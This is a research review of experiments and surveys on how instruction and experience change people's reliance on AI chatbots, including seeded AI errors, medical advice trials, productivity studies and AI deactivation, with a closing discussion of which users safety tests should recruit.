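High error rates are common in these experiments. The advice was wrong in half of the Estonian students' puzzles and in half of the cases for one group of Qazi and colleagues' physicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with radiologists in which a simulated AI was right about the first 10 mammograms, to establish its credibility, and then wrong about 12 of the next 40. The researchers who ran it warn that the results don't transfer directly to clinical practice. The 14-point loss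 in the physicians' trial would shrink to about 1.4 points if only 5% of cases contained errors, instead of half, and physicians reacted to each error in the same way.

That last condition may not hold, because people can become suspicious after seeing repeated mistakes and may stop checking if they rarely see one. A loss of 28 points per flawed case could therefore be larger when errors are rare, so a researcher can't be sure of the effect at a 5% error rate just by recalculating results from a study with a 50% rate.

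### What happens after people reject the advice

The break-even point also depends on how well people do without the AI. If they are right 90% of the time when they reject advice, the same changes in acceptance improve overall accuracy once the AI is wrong in more than about 5% of cases. If they are right only 30% of the time, the threshold rises to about 54%. Making people warier of the same tool can therefore help experts but hurt beginners.

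The Estonian results are an extreme case. Students who rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT solved the puzzle only 32% of the time (22 of 69 attempts). Students who rejected a right answer couldn't solve it at all, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's suggestion from the options. If both groups were equally good at solving puzzles alone, these figures imply that the text would raise accuracy only if ChatGPT were wrong about 88% of the time. That estimate is very rough because it is based on 36 students, and the missing option makes the text look worse than it would in ordinary use, where people can change their minds.

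A lesson can help people do better after they reject advice, as the French workshop seems to have done. Suppose the invented lesson also made people who reject advice right 75% of the time instead of 60%. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, trained people would then be right in 89.6% of cases instead of 87.0%, slightly more often than untrained people (89.4%). The AI error rate at which the lesson breaks even would fall from 25% to about 9%.

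Better prompting could help even more. If a lesson cut the AI's error rate from 10% to 5% and left people's reliance unchanged, accuracy would rise from 89.4% to 93.7%. But people who get better answers may also trust the remaining errors more, as the consultants with the overview may have done.

### When some mistakes matter more

Counting right answers treats all mistakes as equally bad, but staying home with bleeding around the brain is much worse than an unnecessary trip to the emergency department. Suppose a mistake made when the AI is wrong does five times as much harm as one made when it is right. The invented lesson then breaks even when 4(1 − e) = 5 × 12e, or when the AI is wrong in 6.25% of cases. With an error rate of 10%, the lesson would lower accuracy but reduce total harm.

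Conversely, a lesson that makes people warier could be harmful even when it improves accuracy, if rejecting a correct warning is the more dangerous mistake. A study of a health chatbot should therefore report what kinds of errors the chatbot's answers contain, because missed emergencies and false alarms call for different lessons.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reporting separately how often people accept right advice, how often they accept wrong advice, and how often they succeed after rejecting each. A hospital could then combine these rates with its own AI's error rate and its own view of which mistakes matter most. Puppart and Aru report enough detail to do this roughly, which a single average score would not allow.

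When errors are rare, many participants in a realistic test will never see one. Researchers can compromise by assigning some participants to a low error rate and others to a high one. The high-rate group sees enough errors for researchers to measure how people respond, and the low-rate group gives a rough check on whether people respond differently when errors are rare.

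## What harms appear when people use AI without instruction?

In recent experiments, people who got no lesson in using AI often accepted its wrong answers, rarely said "I don't know", and did worse on their own after losing access to it. Members of the public got little help with medical cases from chatbots that could solve the same cases alone. Regular ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI. None of these studies tested whether instruction would have prevented the harm. They differ widely in how closely they resembled ordinary use, and in some, the researchers made sure the AI would be wrong.

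### Medical advice that doesn't reach the user

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a real study much like Team A's invented one. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth group used whatever its members would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

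When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and picked the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and picked the right level of care in under 44.2%. The comparison group picked the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, that ratio implies that about 47% of the comparison group did.

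These chatbots were no better than people's usual sources for choosing care, and worse for working out what might be wrong. The result doesn't show that a chatbot is worse than nothing, because the comparison group had help too.

Bean and colleagues also checked what the chatbots had told people, which helps to show where the knowledge got lost.

| Where a relevant condition appeared | Share of cases |
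|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's conversation with a participant | About 69% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The figure in the second row is about 26 percentage points lower than in the first, probably in large part because people left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. A lesson like Team B's could help with this.

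But at least 34 points were lost after the chatbot had already mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of their suggestions were right. Of the conditions people then listed, 38.7% were right, so people could barely pick out the good suggestions, and describing symptoms better wouldn't fix that by itself.

The test's design may explain some of this second loss. Participants could list as many conditions as they liked without a penalty for wrong ones, but they listed only 1.33 on average. Listing every condition the chatbot suggested would have made them right about 69% of the time. Choosing the right care matters more to a patient than naming the condition, but perfect communication would have raised accuracy on that choice only from about 43% to about 56%.

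The chatbots were also inconsistent. One scenario, like the one in Team A's study, described bleeding around the brain. Two participants typed very similar messages about it, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Training in prompting could not have helped the first person know what to type differently.

The errors in this trial arose naturally, but other features were less realistic. Participants got £2.25 to pretend to be ill, had to consult the model at least once, and used a research chat window connected to the models through an API. The trial took place in autumn 2024, and newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms. But Bean and colleagues warn that higher scores on medical exams don't guarantee better results with real people. When they had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time,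 so a company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients would have missed much of the problem.

### Wrong answers that the researchers arranged

Shaw and Nave (2026), researchers at the Wharton School, found in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that people who consulted a chatbot accepted its wrong answers about 80% of the time. In their first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

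About two-thirds of the participants had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a window and could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half of the puzzles and the obvious wrong answer (a seeded error) to the rest, each with a short explanation.

| | No AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consulted the AI** | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| **Followed its answer after consulting it** | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
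| **Solved the puzzle** | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The 80% figure covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the AI. Across all the puzzles where the AI was set to be wrong, people consulted it and followed its wrong answer about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798). Even that overstates the AI's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to give on their own. The fall in correct answers, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of the harm.

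Access to the AI raised average accuracy to about 51%, even though the AI was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, access would lower accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 64% of the time. The effect on confidence is more worrying. People with AI were 77% confident on average, compared with 65% without it, and those who happened to get more faulty puzzles weren't significantly less confident.

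Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used real AI mistakes but chose the questions to produce them. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Language models learn largely from text, which seldom mentions such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. People in the first experiment could query it live, while people in the others saw wrong answers the researchers had saved.

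*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, a news report for The Next Web (Constantin, 2026), reports that access to AI advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. Both results are in the paper it covers, but they don't come from the same experiment. The drop in "I don't know" answers comes from the second of five experiments and was the largest. In the other four, among participants with no money at stake, the share of such answers fell from 17–36% to 1–6%. The accuracy figures combine participants from several experiments, also with no money at stake.

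These participants lost nothing by guessing, so they had little reason to say "I don't know". In the last three experiments, some people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so it made sense to decline when they were less than 50% sure. In the fourth experiment, people under this rule declined 41% of the time without AI and 8% of the time with it. Judging by their accuracy, they lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

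Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that. Nobody told them which model they were using, and someone used to a better chatbot could reasonably have expected mostly correct advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. By the standard Hullman and colleagues set for decision experiments, the study is good evidence that bad advice left people worse off, but not that they reasoned badly.

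The fifth experiment was more realistic in that the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines. "I don't know" answers still fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake.

### People with the least medical knowledge

A convincing explanation can make wrong advice more harmful, especially for people who know little about the subject. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) studied 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay people judged from photographs whether moles were cancerous. The AI gave its prediction either alone or with an explanation, in the form of similar images, a heat map of the important areas, or text from a language model.

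The written explanations had the largest effects on lay people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, reports that the explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong.

If both those figures are in percentage points, the AI with written explanations does more good than harm as long as it is wrong in less than about 38% of cases (13 ÷ 34). This fits the overall result that lay people became more accurate with every type of explanation, mostly because they deferred to an AI that was usually right.

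The physicians' and lay people's results aren't directly comparable, because the physicians had the harder task of listing possible skin diseases, while the lay people judged moles. The medical students are better evidence that expertise matters, since they did the same task as the physicians and deferred more to wrong advice. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that the people who deferred most were those who did worst without AI.

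This protection comes from domain expertise, which a short lesson about AI can't supply. It might be easier to teach people to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer. Both lay people and physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first. A teacher could recommend forming an opinion first, or the product could require it.

### Worse performance afterwards

AI can also affect how well people work once they no longer have it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everybody did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem without penalty.

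| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fractions (305 people analysed)** | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| **Fractions again (585)** | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| **Reading (168)** | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weaker participants stayed in the AI group.

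The second experiment instead tested everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 12), which is about a fifth of one problem on a three-problem test. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the evidence that it lowers their scores.

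The researchers also made copying unusually easy by giving the assistant each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct one. Participants got the same pay however well they did, and they had no particular reason to improve at fractions. A student revising for an exam might use the same assistant quite differently.

Part of the gap may come from lost practice, since the comparison group had just spent the session solving similar problems unaided. That would still harm somebody trying to learn. The experiments can't show how long the gap lasts, because the test came immediately after the session.

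### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can study AI's effects by taking it away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Of these, 84% used it most often for productivity. Between May and July 2026, a browser extension blocked 36 AI services for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

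Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect (p = 0.028, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19). The two-week group also reported more contact with people in person and no significant change in working time. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes. The break had no significant effect on mood or broader psychological well-being.

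Two weeks after the block ended, the groups differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations. By then, participants' ChatGPT records showed no significant difference in use. If the effect is real, it may have lasted because people kept up the contacts they had made during the block.

Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, while the other group got $5.71. Paying people to give something up may suggest that it is bad for them, the kind of cue that worried Orne. The one-day block was partly meant to reduce this problem, but a day is a much smaller sacrifice than two weeks.

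In the one-day group, 74% completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this difference in dropout. They had planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Their estimate is much smaller and only just reaches significance, so it is more likely to be too high than too low.

### How close did the studies come to ordinary use?

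Participants in every study except the deactivation experiment worked on tasks that researchers had chosen for them.

| Study | Product | Task | Wrong answers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bean and colleagues** | Real models in a research chat window, use required | Invented medical scenarios | Natural | Paid online |
| **Shaw and Nave** | GPT-4o with hidden instructions, use optional | Puzzles | Seeded in about half of cases | Laboratory recruits, and paid online in later experiments |
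| **Marcoccia and colleagues** | Mostly saved answers from one model, use optional until the last experiment | Film questions | Genuine, on questions chosen to cause them | Paid online |
| **Xu and colleagues** | Research tool for diagnosing skin conditions | Medical images | Apparently the tool's own | Lay people and clinicians |
| **Liu and colleagues** | GPT-5 with the solutions supplied, use optional | Fractions and reading | Few or none | Paid online |
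| **Zhao and colleagues** | Participants' own AI assistants, then a block | Their own | Natural, but not measured | Regular users, paid to stop |

The deactivation experiment comes closest to deployment because the researchers studied people's ordinary use. Until the block began, participants had used their own accounts for their own purposes and encountered the AI's mistakes at the usual rate. Some may have taken a course in using AI, in whatever proportion is normal for such users. The experiment could also detect harms such as loneliness, which a 15-minute session is unlikely to produce.

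Zhao and colleagues gave up a lot of control in exchange, so they can't say which conversations affected people's social lives or how often the AI misled anyone. Shaw and Nave could count the mistakes people accepted only because they had decided in advance which answers would be wrong.

Taking AI away may also have a different effect from introducing it. People who lose a tool they rely on might make an extra effort to contact friends, even if getting the tool had never made them see their friends less. The sample also excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, and these may be the people who depend on it most. New users can't take part in a deactivation experiment, so studying their problems requires a different design.

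Some of the carelessness in the online experiments may also be due more to the task than to the AI, since someone paid 30 pence to answer film questions has little reason to check an answer.

### Would a lesson have removed the harm?

None of the researchers randomly assigned lessons in using AI, so their data can only suggest which lessons are worth testing.

Liu and colleagues' second experiment suggests that using AI can make people worse at solving problems. The people with AI solved 71% of the final problems on average, less than people who never had it. Of those with AI, 61% said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI, and the 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. If a lesson persuaded all the answer-seekers to ask for hints,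 and they then did as well as the people who already did so, the AI group's average would rise to about 78%, and the harm would disappear.

That calculation assumes that asking for hints caused the difference. The groups had similar scores before the AI appeared, which slightly supports the assumption. But people who choose hints may care more about solving problems themselves, and telling others to ask for hints wouldn't necessarily make them care more.

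Shaw and Nave's third experiment came closer to testing instruction. They told some participants after every puzzle whether their answer was right, and paid them for right answers. After consulting the AI, these people still accepted most of its wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% for everyone else. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling the two apart. The feedback resembles the practice that a lesson might include, but because the same people were also paid, the experiment can't show whether they had learned something or just tried harder.

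Marcoccia and colleagues propose future research on teaching people how and when language models fail. A warning that models are bad at visual details in films would probably have helped their participants. Ordinary users seldom get such a specific warning, and a general one could make them reject correct answers too, as happened with the Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's mistakes.

It isn't clear whether training people to use AI would make them more or less lonely. In Chen and Bao's study, ten minutes of training led more law students to use a language model. If training makes AI more useful to people, they may ask their colleagues for help even less. A lesson on when to ask a person instead might lead them to ask more often.

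Researchers could test this by giving a lesson to a random half of a group of regular users, then blocking AI for half of those who got it and half of those who didn't. If the lesson halved the effect on loneliness, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, the study would need about 16,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming measurements as precise as those of Zhao and colleagues. Paying half of them $80 each to stay off AI would cost about $640,000.

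## How much training and experience do real users have?

Surveys suggest most workers have had no formal training in AI, although many use it every week. An as-deployed study that recruits ordinary users in 2026 will therefore include many who taught themselves, some complete beginners, and a minority who have taken a course.

### Counting trained workers

Estimates of the minority trained to use AI depend on the survey question. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by CIO Dive, about half of employed adults had taken extra training for work in the past year, but only 12.2% had taken a class or training in using AI.

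In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed a representative US sample about AI at work (summarised in Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw, 2026, *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access to Training*). According to Tech.co's *Study*, a news report on the results, 15.9% of workers said their employer offered AI training. The article gives the same figure for AI use among workers earning under $50,000, so one of the two may be a mistake. The share who received training from their employer could be lower, since not everyone takes a course that an employer offers.

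In a 2026 survey by Jobs for the Future, 36% of employees said they had the training and resources they needed to use AI at work, a smaller share than a year earlier, according to CIO Dive. The question measures how prepared employees feel, and they can feel prepared without having had any training. Employees without a four-year degree were less likely to have received AI training.

Employers' figures are much higher. AARP, the American organisation for older people, found that 83% of organisations had provided AI-related training in the past year. Both sets of figures can be right, because an organisation counts even if it trained only a few people. If all organisations were the same size and those 83% each trained a fifth of their staff, about 17% of workers would have had training.

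These percentages don't show what people learned. Pew's category would include both an hour on writing prompts and a course on checking output. Workers' reasons for wanting training suggest that they mostly want to learn to operate AI rather than to catch its mistakes. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reports that their most common reasons include expecting that few future jobs will be done without AI and that it will make work easier and raise productivity.

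The surveys also cover only workers. They can't show how many schoolchildren or retired people have had a lesson in using a chatbot.

### Using AI often

Estimates of how often people use AI vary even more. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a study by Gallup, Jobs for the Future and another partner in which 28% of US employees used AI at least weekly. eWeek's *Nearly 90% of Workers Are Using AI at Work* describes a survey of workers in which 41% used it daily and another 33% several times a week. This second survey probably reached unusually keen users or counted use more generously, so its other results may be more representative of AI users than of workers in general.

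Of those workers, 46% had learned to use AI through trial and error, and about 33% had received training from their employer. WHO's *Nearly 90% of Workers Are Using AI at Work* (2026), a short summary of the same survey of 1,000 people, instead gives 33% as the share with *access* to training. A researcher counting trained users can't treat access to training as training received.

Training can also come before any experience. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes more than 106,000 surveys that public workers completed before taking an AI course. About half of the workers had never used generative AI, and 19% of those didn't know whether their employer allowed it. People who sign up for a course aren't a random sample of public workers, but many of them will finish it with training but little experience, unlike self-taught daily users, who have experience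 but no training.

### What people learn from repeated use

Practice can make people less careful. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation from five options. An AI's prediction appeared above every biography, with or without highlighted words to explain it. The researchers included exactly one wrong prediction in each block of five biographies so they could track overreliance over time.

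Overreliance generally rose as people did more tasks. In the group that did all 50 tasks in one session, the researchers' regression implies that people accepted about 47% of wrong predictions in the first block and 60% in the last. The time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

Tiredness could explain this, so other participants did the blocks in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Spacing out the blocks didn't clearly help. In this group, overreliance rose among people who saw explanations and fell slightly among people who didn't, but Zhang and colleagues warn against reading much into the difference with so few participants. Some people found ten sessions annoying, so the short sessions may not have prevented tiredness.

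Participants who worked in one session without explanations probably became more accurate overall by trusting the AI more, even though their overreliance rose. The same regressions imply that their acceptance of correct predictions also rose, from about 78% to 87%, and four out of five predictions were correct. Somebody who uses a fairly reliable chatbot every day might similarly get better results on average while missing more of its errors.

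### New users and long-standing users

AI companies can compare far more people than a laboratory can. Anthropic (2026) analysed conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in February 2026. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. They also brought it more work tasks and fewer personal questions. The gap fell to about 3 points when the analysis compared people only within the same narrow type of task, and was about 4 points when it also accounted for the model, the country and the kind of use.

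Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Its judgments could reasonably indicate whether people got what they asked for, but they are a poor guide to whether people caught mistakes. If Claude gives a wrong answer that it can't recognise as wrong and the user accepts it, the conversation may count as a success.

McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, sees the gap as evidence that people can develop skill with AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) quotes him: "The longer you've been using it, the stronger this effect." Anthropic's report is more cautious, acknowledging that early adopters may have been different from the start and that people who got poor results may have left.

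Departures alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of new users succeed in 70% of their conversations and the other half in 50%, for an average of 60%, and nobody improves. If three-quarters of the more successful users and a quarter of the less successful ones are still there after six months, the remaining users will average 65%, 5 points more than newcomers. Matching conversations by task or country wouldn't remove this difference if the successful users were better at explaining what they wanted.

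An employer could separate the effect of learning from the effect of users dropping out by giving a random half of its staff the tool six months early, then testing everyone on the same day with the same model. The test would have to include people who had stopped using the tool.

### Experienced developers who got slower

The best-known experiment on experienced professionals comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

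The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025 for $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, along with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39%). They spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time prompting, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

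Before each task, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed, by an average of 24%. After the study, they still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a serious problem for self-teaching, because people who can't tell that a tool is slowing them down have little reason to change how they use it. The mistake is understandable, since no developer did the same task both with and without AI.

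Perhaps the developers hadn't learned to use Cursor. Platformer, a technology newsletter, argues more broadly that disappointing results from AI at work are partly "a skill issue". Only seven of the 16 developers (44%) had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models.

However, the researchers gave the developers live basic training and checked that they could get Cursor to edit files, accept its changes and undo them. The researchers also gave them feedback during the study. In this report's terms, this was a trained-user condition with instruction in operating the tool.

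Becker and colleagues also looked for signs of learning. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference, and the slowdown didn't clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of use.

For the two developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, the estimated effect of AI on speed was roughly zero. The paper at first identified only one such developer, who worked about 25% faster with AI, and this seemed to support the objection. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told the researchers that he or she had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. This developer had been slower with AI.

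The reply makes it unlikely that a few hours of unfamiliarity caused the slowdown. It can't rule out that months of practice would have helped, because two people are far too few to show what highly experienced users can do. Becker and colleagues accept that much more experience might have produced a speedup. They add that people who rely on AI for months may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more useful even if they hadn't become better at using it.

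### What has changed since early 2025

The 19% slowdown is a result about older tools. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Many used agents, which are AI tools that can carry out a series of steps on their own. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18% for returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for new ones (15% less to 9% more).

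Returning developers may have gained more because they had more practice, but the trial can't show this. The intervals overlap, only 10 developers came back, and the tools had improved in the meantime.

METR considers even the overall figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

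Holding back tasks from an experiment can change the measured effect of AI considerably. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take 1.9 hours and two take half an hour, so AI saves 19% of the total time. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the experiment, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%.

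METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. Its newest experiment, a November pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because the pilot compared two products, it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

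AI can also speed up work more than it increases usable output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a 2026 study in which AI tools helped developers write much more code, but the amount of software they released grew less.

The refusals are a problem for as-deployed studies generally, because as a tool becomes part of ordinary work, the people who depend on it most become the hardest to assign to a group without it. The deactivation experiment on loneliness also missed some of these people.

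### Experience with last year's tools

Even long-time AI users may be new to the product they are using. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years, using AI for programming for 19 months, and using agents for seven months. Recording only how long they had used AI would have overstated their experience with current tools.

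People with more AI experience reported larger gains. The median participant claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but METR doubts such estimates because developers in its first trial badly misjudged the effect. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

### How long does a lesson last?

Many of the training experiments tested people on the day of the lesson, and the French pupils took their test only two days later. The better prompting in the Toronto programming course lasted until the final exam, but those students had a whole course to practise it.

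People may keep prompting well for longer than they keep checking answers, because a good prompt brings an immediate reward. Someone who checks ten answers and finds nothing wrong may stop checking, even if she remembers how. A follow-up test of what people learned would miss this, so researchers also need to observe what people do.

People can also remember a lesson that is no longer true. Suppose a course teaches nurses to ignore a chatbot's dose calculations because it gets half of them wrong, while the nurses get 70% right on their own. An update then raises the chatbot's accuracy to 95%. Another course teaches nurses to check each calculation against a reference table, which lets them correct 80% of the chatbot's errors without rejecting any right answers. The nurses' accuracy would be as follows:

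| What nurses do | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept every answer** | 50% | 95% |
| **Ignore the chatbot and calculate alone** | 70% | 70% |
| **Check every answer** | 90% | 99% |

The advice to ignore the chatbot raised nurses' accuracy by 20 percentage points before the update but lowers it by 25 points afterward, so nurses who have forgotten the advice now do better than those who remember it. Checking still improves accuracy after the update, but by 4 points instead of 40, which may no longer justify the time.

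An update can also introduce a new weakness that a list of old ones won't include. The earlier experiments suggest that specific warnings may work better than general ones, but specific warnings are also the most likely to go out of date. Somebody needs to retest the specific warnings in a course after each major update and tell past students what has changed. AARP found that employers who run their own programmes mostly provide ongoing training, which would at least make such corrections possible.

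### Three populations

A first-time user, a habitual user and someone who has just had a lesson could use the same health chatbot differently. The first-time user might type "bad headache" and take the first answer. The habitual user might describe every symptom but accept the advice without checking it, because the chatbot has usually been right. The person who has just had a lesson might describe as much but also check the advice for errors, though perhaps only for a short time after the lesson. Testing one of these users doesn't show how the others would do.

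The mix of users also changes. Anthropic found that personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of use on Claude's website and app between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because new sign-ups brought in more casual users. As a product grows, its average user can become less experienced even while each individual gains experience. Studies of products as deployed therefore need to report when their users were studied, as well as the date of the model.

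The answer also depends on whether researchers sample conversations or account holders. If half of a chatbot's users have 20 conversations a month and the other half have one, heavy users will account for about 95% of a random sample of conversations but only about half of a random sample of account holders. A study therefore needs to report which kind of sample it used.

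## Which users should be tested for which kind of harm?

First-time users, habitual users and people who have just been trained can get very different results from the same chatbot. A safety study should choose which of them to recruit based on the harm it is testing for. The least prepared people likely to use the product matter most in tests for accidental harm to users, while capable and determined users matter more in tests for deliberate harm to others.

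An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 95 of every 100 users have little skill with a chatbot and five are very good with it. If 2% of the unskilled users and 0.5% of the skilled ones are harmed by following bad health advice, there will be about 1.93 injuries per 100 users. A study of unskilled people alone would give an estimate of 2, which is only slightly too high. Now suppose 100 people with the same mix of skills want help with a serious crime, and 0.1% of the unskilled and 20% of the skilled get enough help to succeed. They will commit about 1.1 crimes. A study of unskilled people alone would give an estimate of 0.1, missing about nine-tenths of the crimes.

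Good results from untrained users are reassuring about accidents but not about crime. If untrained people use a health chatbot safely, trained people probably will too. But if untrained people get no useful help with a dangerous task, a skilled person still might. If untrained people do get useful help, the developer has a serious problem and doesn't need to train anyone to find it.

### Accidental harm

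Some users may be less prepared than untrained study participants. Adults who sign up for paid online studies can at least follow written instructions and use a website. A team testing a health chatbot would also need to recruit people who read poorly, as drug companies do when they test labels. It would need to report their results separately, because a low average error rate can hide a high rate in a small group.

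Training can make accidents more likely. Among the Boston Consulting Group consultants, those who had learned to prompt GPT-4 made the most mistakes on the misleading case, though the difference between them and untrained users could have been due to chance. A company that plans to publish a prompting guide should also test people who have read it.

Some harms take months to develop. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular case, from overdependence, a pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgement and learning. Beginners haven't had time to form that pattern, so a study of overdependence needs habitual users.

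Accidents can also hurt someone other than the user. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented. A law firm would learn little about that risk from testing members of the public. The participants should be lawyers with whatever training their firms provide, working to realistic deadlines, because skilled professionals may accept plausible errors when they lack the time to check or haven't been taught where AI tends to fail.

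### Deliberate misuse

AI developers worry about different attackers. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. Amazon's policy refers to someone who isn't an expert in the subject, and OpenAI's to a novice with a basic technical background. Magic's describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. Four of the policies don't describe an attacker. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker before running a test, since nobody can judge whether participants are realistic without knowing whom they represent.

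In these policies, "novice" usually means someone new to a subject such as biology, who may still have used chatbots every day for years. A study that recruits people new to both biology and AI may therefore be testing a weaker attacker than the one in the policy.

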